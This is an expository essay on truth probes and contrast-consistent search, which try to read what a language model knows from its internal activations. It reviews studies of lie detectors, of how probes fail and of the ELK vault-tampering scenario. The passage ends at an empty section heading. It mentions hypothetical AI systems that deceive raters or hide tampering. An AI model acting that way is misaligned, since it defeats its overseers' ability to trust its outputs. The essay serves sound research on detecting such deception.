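# Whose Truth Does a Truth Probe Read? The Model's Own Knowledge, Claims in the Prompt and Simulated Speakers' Beliefs

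## What truth probes measure and what they can be confused with

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a statement and returns a score for whether the statement is true. Researchers usually make one by running the model on statements whose truth they already know, recording the internal numbers and fitting the classifier to the labels. Probes are attractive because a model's output can differ from the information in its internal state. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, give two reasons why. A model trained to imitate human text may pick up common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that look right may learn to produce errors that human raters cannot detect. In both cases, the right answer might still be present in the internal state,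 and a probe might recover it.

High accuracy on a test set turns out to be weak evidence that a probe has done this. Seeing why takes a little machinery.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. Each layer in the model's stack computes one vector per token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. Each of these vectors is called an activation. The activation for a sentence's closing full stop can therefore depend on the whole sentence, while the activation for its second word cannot depend on the words that follow.

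A linear probe takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector with one weight for each component of $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe measures how far $x$ lies along $\theta$, so people call $\theta$ the truth direction.

Logistic regression chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average penalty over $n$ labelled statements,

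$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A confident wrong score costs far more than a hesitant one. The other common choice needs no optimisation at all. It is the average activation over the true statements minus the average over the false ones, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call the mass-mean direction:

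$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

These two methods can give different directions from the same data. Suppose the activations also vary with some feature that has nothing to do with truth, and suppose the direction of that feature is not at right angles to the direction of truth. Logistic regression will tilt $\theta$ to cancel the unwanted feature, which sorts the training statements better but moves $\theta$ away from the direction along which the model represents truth. In the difference of means, the feature averages out, because it is as common among the true statements as among the false. (To classify new statements of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark put the tilt back, multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix.)

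### Marks and Tegmark's statement sets

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that a model's ignorance would not affect the results. Their best-known set fills the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with cities of more than 500,000 people, with one true and one false statement for each. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so that the country name alone does not indicate whether a statement is true. Other sets pair Spanish words with English meanings or compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, and others negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or".

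In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark chose where in a sentence to read by using an intervention, which means changing activations during a run and watching the output. They gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and swapped in, one at a time, activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Swaps over the statement's last word and the punctuation after it were among those that pushed the output from FALSE towards TRUE. They therefore trained their probes on the activation over the punctuation mark, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

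The probes transferred well in the two larger models. After training on number comparisons alone ("larger than" and "smaller than"), every type of probe Marks and Tegmark tried classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. They also added the mass-mean direction from the city statements and their negations to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations over false translations. This moved the model's TRUE/FALSE judgement 85% of the way to the one it gives for true translations. The logistic-regression direction from the same data moved it 33% of the way.

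Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes respond to probable text rather than to truth. In the city statements, truth and the model's own probability for the text correlate at 0.85, so a probe could easily confuse the two. In the negated city statements, the correlation is −0.63. For example, the model rates France the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on text with likely or unlikely endings, and no factual content, did worse than chance on some sets of this kind. This is decent evidence that the truth probes detect more than plausibility, but it isn't conclusive. The mass-mean direction from the likely/unlikely text still moved the 13-billion-parameter model 70% of the way in the intervention, a result they list among their open questions.

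*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that training a model to predict text could give it a truth direction. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false. The model first memorised the individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false statements along a line, because the truth of earlier statements helped it predict what came next. If real models acquire the direction this way, they use it to predict the rest of the document, so it is an open question whether the direction records facts or the reliability of the writer.

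*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) still trains its probe on plain statements, following the Marks and Tegmark protocol, and warns that such a probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

### The reporter that learns the wrong lesson

Before any of these experiments, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the difficulty using a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans judge the plan by the predicted footage. That footage is the same whether the plan ends with the diamond on its pedestal or with a thief having tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond there. But the predictor could not predict the faked footage without somehow representing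 the tampering, so it would help to have a way to get that information out of it.

One can add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on scenes simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer, hoping that it generalises to the others. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer. The human simulator works out what a human would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. On scenes that humans judge correctly, both give the same answers and have the same loss, so the training data provide no reason to prefer the translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. The two reporters give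 different answers only on scenes that would fool a human, which are the scenes where a reporter is needed.

A truth probe trained on human labels can learn to predict what the labellers believe instead of what the model knows. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as distinct from what people know or what they think the model knows. Some methods use no labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to opposite answers to a question. These methods don't depend on labellers, but it is still unclear whose knowledge they detect.

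### Four things one probe may follow

In ordinary text the human labeller is only one of many parties whose view a probe could pick up. Four candidates matter most.

A probe may follow the model's own knowledge, provisionally defined as the answer the model represents when the prompt contains only the question. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) measure something similar, the "default belief". This is a stance that the model's ordinary assistant persona (the character its output is consistent with) takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check for it by sampling five answers to each question.

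A probe may instead follow an asserted claim, which is something the prompt states, true or not. Sometimes that is the desired behaviour. A good summary of a document repeats the document's errors, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) accordingly treats agreement with the context separately from factual correctness. A probe may also follow an attributed belief, which is what the model represents a character, user or speaker as thinking. Or it may follow the prescribed answer, which is the one the instructions, examples or role call for.

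The example below adapts a prompt from Farquhar and colleagues in which a character called Alice gives her opinion of a film review. The review is plainly negative, and the probe must choose between the completions "It is positive" and "It is negative". The table shows its choice under each reading, first for the review alone and then for three prompts that add to it.

| If the probe follows… | Review alone | "Alice thinks it is positive." Instruction: agree with Alice | "Alice thinks it is positive." Instruction: contradict Alice | "It is positive. Alice disagrees." Instruction: agree with Alice |
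|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own knowledge | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| an asserted claim | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| an attributed belief | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| the prescribed answer | negative | positive | negative | negative |

Strictly, "Alice thinks it is positive" makes a claim only about Alice. The table is based on the assumption that a probe tracking claims responds to the words "it is positive" wherever they appear, which is the crude behaviour one would worry about.

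With the review alone, every row gives the same answer, because there is no claim about the review to repeat and no character to have a view, and a plain question calls for the correct answer. The same is true of "The city of Baghdad is in China". The model has the information that this is false, most texts place Baghdad in Iraq, most speakers believe it is there, and a request to state a fact about Baghdad calls for the answer Iraq. A probe that tracked any one of these four would score nearly perfectly on such statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this. They exclude compliance with instructions from their notion of truth, giving the example of a prompt that asks for a wrong answer about Paris, and they do not try to separate true statements from widely believed ones.

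If a probe gives "positive" in the second column, Alice's opinion with an instruction to agree, it is not following the model's own knowledge, but it could be following any of the other three. The last two columns distinguish those three, so each row has a different pattern of answers across the three prompts.

### Aliasing

Two properties are aliased when they coincide on all the training data, so that no fit to those data can tell them apart. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies aliasing in prompts that tell a model to deceive. It labels each trial for whether the deceptive instruction is present and for whether the model's answer is false. The more often the model obeys, the more the two labels agree, and the more a probe fitted to one will look like a probe for the other. In one of the paper's constructions, the inserted response names no value, so the label for false answers never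 varies and an accuracy score has nothing to rank.

A small calculation shows how badly an aliased probe can go wrong. Suppose an activation is the sum of two parts, $x = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2$, where $f_1$ is $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, $f_2$ does the same for some other property such as obeying an instruction, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions along which the model represents them. In the training data $f_1 = f_2$ throughout. The mean over true statements is then $v_1 + v_2$ and the mean over false ones is $-(v_1 + v_2)$, which makes the mass-mean direction $\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = 2(v_1 + v_2)$. On the training data it separates true from false without error. Now give the probe a true statement that breaks the instruction, with $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = -1$:

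$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}^\top x = 2(v_1+v_2)^\top(v_1 - v_2) = 2\left(\lVert v_1\rVert^2 - \lVert v_2\rVert^2\right)$$

The score is negative whenever $v_2$ is longer than $v_1$. So if the model represents the other property more strongly than truth, the probe classifies true statements of this kind as false and false ones as true.

von Klinski and colleagues found something close to this in a real model. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements, with the negated versions, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it where truth and obedience pull apart. A typical item asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and offers "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting instruction, against "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is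 guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.07. The probe preferred the false answer about 93 times in 100. The format of the training text does not explain this, because a version that they trained on the same statements in a chat layout reached only 0.105.

The same probe scored 0.982 on another of their tests, in which the prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them. These made another wrong answer the likelier continuation, but the probe still favoured the true one, so it cannot simply be following the prescribed answer in general. The two results may differ because the negated statements in the probe's training data had already separated truth from likelihood, while nothing there separated truth from compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues hypothesise that compliance is entangled with plain statements because later training teaches models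 to be honest, so a falsehood may itself register internally as a breach of instructions.

To fix this, they added training questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, filled in both the wrong and the right answer, and labelled each by its factual correctness. They also added a set of statements about chemical symbols. The new probe scored 1.000 on both tests. They call this not very surprising, since they had built the training data to separate those properties, and they expect many more confounders that they did not identify.

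## Contrast-consistent search and the search for knowledge without labels

Von Klinski and colleagues repaired their probe by giving it more labelled examples, but that doesn't help with questions nobody can answer, because someone has to know the right answer to write a label. In December 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to fit a truth probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the answer to a clear-cut yes-no question. If a model represents truth along some direction, opposite answers should therefore land at opposite ends of it. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a model to behave that way, and most of the early criticism was about whether they were right.

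### How CCS works

CCS turns each question $q_i$ with two possible answers into a contrast pair, which consists of the question followed by each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$). For film reviews, the two endings might be "Positive" and "Negative". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

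These two activations differ in two ways. One text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and one text is true while the other is false. A probe that merely detected the word "Yes" would give the two texts opposite scores every time and would be useless. So CCS subtracts from each activation the average over its own half of the data:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

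The "Yes" texts and the "No" texts need separate averages because subtracting a single average from all the texts would leave the gap between the two groups.

A simplified case shows what the subtraction achieves. Suppose every activation is the sum of a constant $c$, a part $a$ that depends on the answer word, and a part $v$ that depends on truth:

$$\phi(x_i^+) = c + a + t_i v, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = c - a - t_i v$$

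Here $t_i$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is the right answer and $-1$ if "No" is. If each answer is right half the time, the $t_i$ average to zero, so $\mu^+ = c + a$ and $\mu^- = c - a$. Subtracting these means removes the effect of the answer word and leaves the truth part, $t_i v$ and $-t_i v$, intact. But if "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the $t_i$ average 0.8, and the subtraction removes $0.8v$ as well. For the questions where "Yes" is right, the truth part shrinks to a fifth of its size. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that Burns and colleagues balanced all their training sets, and shows that imbalance can make CCS fail. Balancing a set requires knowing the answers, so it uses some information from labels.

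The next step fits a linear probe of the usual form, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $p(x)$ stands for the probability that the text $x$ is true. In place of labels, the fit uses two penalties:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The CCS loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence penalties, averaged over all the contrast pairs. The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it would allow a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The confidence penalty rules that out by requiring one of the two probabilities to be near zero, but on its own it would allow a probe that outputs 0 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text has a consistency penalty of 0.01 and a confidence penalty of 0.04, for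 a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a total of 0.25. Burns and colleagues fit the probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

The probe's outputs don't measure the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023) that a probe giving a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 can lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

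To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\big)$$

The CCS loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false. Replacing $\theta$ and $b$ with $-\theta$ and $-b$ turns every output $p$ into $1-p$. If the outputs for each pair add up to 1, this leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that scores true texts near 1 has the same loss as one that scores false texts near 1. CCS sorts the questions into two groups, and something else has to determine which group has the answer "Yes".

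Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell which group is true without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group that statement falls into is the false one. They offer this as a possibility in principle. In their experiments, they scored both labellings against the right answers in the test set and reported the higher accuracy. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means a CCS probe can never score below 50%. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) normalises activations in the same way and still treats the sign as a separate choice.

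### Accuracy against the model's own answers

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models released between 2019 and 2021. The ten datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions, and each had about nine prompt wordings. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), fitted the probe on 60% of them and tested it on the rest.

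The natural comparison is with the model's output. In the zero-shot baseline, the researchers put the question to the model without worked examples and take whichever answer has the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer word, so a calibrated version shifts the threshold until the predictions split evenly. Logistic regression with the right labels shows roughly how much a linear probe could extract. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models. Burns and colleagues left the sixth, T0, out of their averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. (The row for the top principal component belongs to a simpler method, which comes up below.)

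| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS is on average four percentage points more accurate than the calibrated output, and its accuracy varies about half as much from one prompt wording to another. This gain closes about a quarter of the gap between the output and the probe trained on labels, and CCS still gets 29% of the questions wrong. More than half of the average gain comes from T5, and on RoBERTa CCS does slightly worse than the output.

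Many people were surprised at the time that a method without labels could match the model's output at all. Burns and colleagues have some evidence that CCS doesn't just read off the answer the model is about to give, which would have been a less interesting result. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words and placed the label before the product review instead of after it, so that the model's output at the last token should carry little information about the answer. The best accuracy they could get from the output was 71.6%, while CCS reached 93.7%. The direction CCS finds also carries over between tasks. A probe fitted to product reviews alone averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately.

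*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared CCS with a newer method that also uses no labels, and the newer method gave right answers more often. CCS scored 67.0% against 77.0% on school maths problems, 63.0% against 90.9% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 53.0% against 68.0% on a set called Alpaca. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two signs.

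All of these figures measure correctness on plain questions. Like Marks and Tegmark's city statements, these questions can't separate the model's own knowledge from common opinion.

### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues ran one test in which the prompt encouraged wrong answers. Before the real question, they put seven others with absurd answers, such as that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. A model trained to continue text should follow a run of wrong answers with another, even if it has the information to answer correctly.

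The test worked as they hoped for UnifiedQA. The accuracy of the calibrated output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the first evidence that a model's output can follow the context while a probe does not.

This evidence is thin, and Burns and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. The prefix hardly affected the other five models, with changes of about three points or less in either direction, so they provided little test of whether CCS could resist it. (On DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points and the model's output only 0.8.) A prefix with correct answers also had much the same effect as the one with wrong answers, so the drop may come from the oddness of putting trivia before a film review. Burns and colleagues also listed UnifiedQA's most probable next words on film reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first, but with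 it many of the top words were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. They take this as some sign that the model was imitating its context, though a number is an irrelevant answer to a question about a review rather than a wrong one.

The result also depends on which part of the model CCS reads. The CCS figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's output.

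The prefix also tests only one kind of pressure. It sets a pattern of wrong answers, but it makes no claim about the question at hand and includes nobody with an opinion on it. The robustness does not hold in long conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that CCS usually does worse than chance on questions relevant to the conversation.

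### The argument from few truth-like features

Burns also made a larger argument for the approach, which concerns future models that know things people don't and does not require CCS to find the model's own knowledge at the first attempt. He acknowledged that the experiments did not show that one could distinguish what a model believes from what a person would say, and he suspected that current models might represent only what a person would say.

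It starts from the claim that such a model will represent truth even where no human knows the answer. If a prompt contains very hard questions, all answered correctly, followed by another hard question, a good enough predictor should continue with a correct answer. To do that, it has to work out that the earlier answers were correct, so computing whether a text is true is useful to it.

The next claim is that few features other than truth will give opposite scores to opposite answers. The model will probably also represent what a human would say, because humans wrote so much of its training text. But there is no reason for it to compute what Bill Gates would think of each sentence unless the prompt mentions him. One can collect these features by running a search like CCS repeatedly, each time for a feature uncorrelated with those already found.

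The last step is to pick the right item from the list. Burns expected this to take one to three bits of information and thought that ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would still be manageable. Suppose the list has two items, the model's own belief and what a human would say. On questions beyond any human, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50/50, while the feature for the model's belief should be confident. The problem is harder if a third feature represents what a deceptive AI would say. Burns suggested that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so the places where its answers differ from the model's belief should be easier to predict from the liar's representation than from the honest one.

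The weak point is the assumption that the list of truth-like features is short. Language models are good at role-play, and each role has its own views about what is true. A model that can write as a Marxist historian, a young-earth creationist or a tabloid astrologer may have a truth-like feature for each of them, and these would agree on most questions and disagree in overlapping ways. Burns concedes in his Bill Gates example that a character's view becomes worth computing once the prompt mentions the character, and prompts often mention characters. The list might be short for a bare question but much longer in the situations where one most needs the probe. The model's own belief might still be the strongest signal, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

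The number of candidate directions can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Suppose a model stores each of $d$ facts on its own axis, and the negation of a fact is the same vector reversed. Then any direction whose components are all $+1$ or $-1$ gives every fact and its negation opposite scores of full strength. There are $2^d$ such directions, or 1,024 for ten facts, and only one is right about every fact. Real models are unlikely to store individual facts this way. But if they store groups of facts this way, such as the claims on which two political parties differ, every combination of groups gives another direction that passes the test.

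### Roger's twenty probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger looked for rival directions in UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Some of his results favour CCS. A single probe fitted to all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS finds something that the datasets share.

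Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After twenty rounds, average accuracy had dropped only slightly. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% for the first direction to 91% for the second. Combinations of these directions often worked as well, so by his count it would take at least 20 bits to single out the right one, whereas Burns had hoped for three or fewer.

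Burns replied that twenty directions at right angles to each other need not classify texts in twenty different ways. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes will separate them, and all of those planes sort the texts in the same way. For example, suppose every true text is at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and every false one is at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Each axis is then a perfect classifier, so all the axes give the same answers even though they are at right angles. Another of Roger's results fits this explanation. When he removed the component of the activations along the mass-mean direction, the accuracy of both CCS and a labelled probe dropped to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature, which CCS locates imprecisely.

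Burns has the stronger argument here. We can't infer from the number of directions how many rival views a model represents. That would take texts on which the candidate views give different answers, and these datasets contain hardly any.

Two of Roger's other findings are harder to answer. First, random, untrained probes had about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because of the free choice of sign. So 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS. Burns agreed, but noted that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. Second, trained probes sometimes had a higher CCS loss on test data than the best constant guess, which gives 0.4 to every text and has a loss of 0.2. They often rated "Yes" and "No" both true, or both false, for the same question, so they lacked the consistency that was supposed to identify them as truth probes. They stayed accurate only because the probability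 for the right answer tended to be more extreme.

Roger also added a few words after the answer. When the probes read GPT-J's last layer, a suffix such as "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate but did not affect logistic regression. Reading eight layers earlier reduced the problem. The last layer of a model that predicts the next token may keep only information relevant to that token, and so may lose information about whether an earlier sentence is true.

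### The simpler method that does almost as well

If CCS probes can be accurate without being consistent, something other than the consistency loss must be producing the accuracy. Burns and colleagues' own results suggest that it comes from the direction along which the differences between paired representations vary most. They tested a method that uses no probabilities, called contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component, or CRC-TPC. It takes the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and sorts the questions by whether their difference falls on the positive or the negative side of it. Its average accuracy is 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. A variant that looks for a direction along which the differences have two separate peaks gets 70.2%. Depending on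 the variant and the version of the paper's results, these methods reach 97% to 99% of the accuracy of CCS.

The method's success therefore comes almost entirely from the contrast pairs. Subtracting the model's activations on the "No" text from those on the "Yes" text cancels most of what the two have in common, and the largest remaining difference is usually related to which text is true.

A short calculation explains why the two methods agree so well. Write $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ for the positions of the two normalised activations along a direction. Both average zero, so the quantity that the top principal component maximises is

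$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \mathbb{E}\big[(s^+)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s^-)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^+ s^-\big]$$

The two squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Variance therefore roughly captures both CCS penalties. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS itself as an eigenvalue problem, the kind of calculation that also yields principal components. Their version has an exact solution and performs about as well as the original.

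This account is less reassuring than the logical one, because it implies that CCS finds whatever differs most between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts after normalisation. CCS finds truth if that is the biggest difference, but nothing in the method favours truth over a bigger difference introduced by the prompt.

### Negated statements and the limits of consistency

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b with negations, the simplest kind of sentence where logic matters. They began with labelled probes, following a design by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on a model's activations over true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann's versions generalised well to new topics, but five of the six did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Performance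 was still surprisingly poor after they added negated statements from another topic and the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

For CCS they used each sentence and its negation as the contrast pair. The linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but their accuracy was only 53% to 56%. Across all the variants they tried, accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest score a CCS probe can have, to 57%. So a probe can satisfy the consistency and confidence conditions almost perfectly on real activations and still carry next to no information about truth. Roger had found the opposite case, accurate probes with a high loss.

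When they allowed a slightly more complex probe with one hidden layer, they found that in two of the three model layers they read from, it had learned to tell affirmative sentences from negated ones, a distinction normalisation should have removed. Subtracting averages doesn't always remove it. Suppose a component of the activation is $+1$ for affirmative sentences and $-1$ for negated ones, except that 5% of sentences have the wrong sign. The average over the affirmative half is 0.9. After subtraction, 95% of the affirmative sentences sit at $+0.1$ and the rest at $-1.9$, and the negated half is the mirror image. Both halves now average zero, but the sign of the component still distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences 95% of the time.

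These experiments cover only one model and three late layers, and Roger's results suggest that late layers are a bad place to probe a next-token predictor. GPT-J, the only next-token predictor in Burns and colleagues' tests, had one of the lowest CCS scores. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better normalisation might help, but their main objection is to the principle behind CCS.

A probe can be perfectly consistent without being a truth probe. For any property of sentences, such as being commonly believed, a probe could give a sentence the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and give its negation the probability that the original sentence is false or not commonly believed. These probabilities sum to 1. The problem doesn't depend on this example, which may seem contrived because it applies one rule to affirmative sentences and another to negations. Anyone who takes exactly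 one side on every question satisfies the consistency condition, however wrong they are, and if they hold their views firmly, they also satisfy the confidence condition. Adding more axioms of probability would rule out only people whose beliefs are incoherent. A proof published at the end of 2023 shows that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed a set of criteria for belief, of which coherence is only one.

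Burns could accept all of this, because his larger argument uses consistency only to find candidates and other clues to choose among them. The argument depends on how many candidates there are and whether the model's own knowledge is easy to tell from the rest. These early experiments could not settle either question, because none included a character whose opinion differed from the right answer.

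## Experiments with random words and a character's opinion

Early work had not tested whether CCS follows the facts or a character's opinion. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research did so by giving Alice, the character from the film-review example, a randomly chosen opinion. On their largest model, CCS followed Alice's opinion. The researchers also proved two theorems showing that the CCS loss alone cannot identify a model's knowledge.

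### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns any rule $h$ that gives each question a 0 or a 1. The rule can have nothing to do with the right answer. Build a probe from it by setting

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Both CCS penalties then vanish:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

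The averaged answer $\tilde p(q_i)$ equals $h(q_i)$, so for every way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe sorts them that way and has the lowest possible loss.

This example uses four film reviews, two favourable and two unfavourable, each with either "Banana" or "Shed" added to the end regardless of what the review says. Each review yields a contrast pair, such as one text ending "positive. Banana" and another ending "negative. Banana". The table gives each probe's score for the "positive" text first, then its score for the "negative" text.

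| Review | Added word | Truth probe | "Banana" probe | Constant probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| favourable | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| unfavourable | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| unfavourable | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **CCS loss** | | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The constant probe has a confidence penalty of 0.25 on every pair. The other two have no penalty, although the "Banana" probe is right about the sentiment of only two of the four reviews.

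The "Banana" probe in the table has to combine two words, because it gives a text a score of 1 if "positive" comes with "Banana" or "negative" comes with "Shed". A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts of a pair the same score, so its consistency penalty would be 1 on every review. Whether a linear probe can read the combination of the two words from a model's activations is a separate question, discussed below.

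Real probes never reach zero loss, because the function $\sigma$ never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem covers imperfect probes, and it needs a small repair to the loss. The original confidence penalty favours probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1, for no good reason, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1 - p(x_i^+),\, 1 - p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

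Now take any probe $p$, let $f_p(q)$ be its yes-or-no answer to each question, and let $g(q)$ be any other set of answers. Where $f_p$ and $g$ agree, leave the probe's outputs alone. Where they disagree, replace $p$ by $1-p$ for both texts. In symbols,

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \big[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\big], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

The new probe gives the answers $g$ and has the same loss as the old one. For example, a probe that scores a pair 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency penalty and a symmetric confidence penalty of 0.01 each. Flipping both outputs gives 0.1 and 0.8, and both penalties are still 0.01. Ten questions allow 1,024 sets of answers, so for any probe fitted to ten questions, there are 1,023 other probes with the same loss and different answers.

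The theorems show that these rival probes exist as functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that a linear probe can compute them from a model's activations, or that training would find them. Being linear restricts a probe more on new questions than on the training set. If the activation vectors have more components than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of those texts, but an arbitrary labelling won't carry over to new ones. A serious rival to truth has to be something the model represents strongly and that varies across the dataset.

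Supervised learning has a similar problem, since countless functions fit any finite set of labelled examples, and nobody thinks this refutes it. But labels at least exclude the functions that give wrong answers on the training questions, while the CCS loss excludes none of them. What CCS finds then depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure, so the case for CCS has to rest on experiments.

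### Banana and Shed

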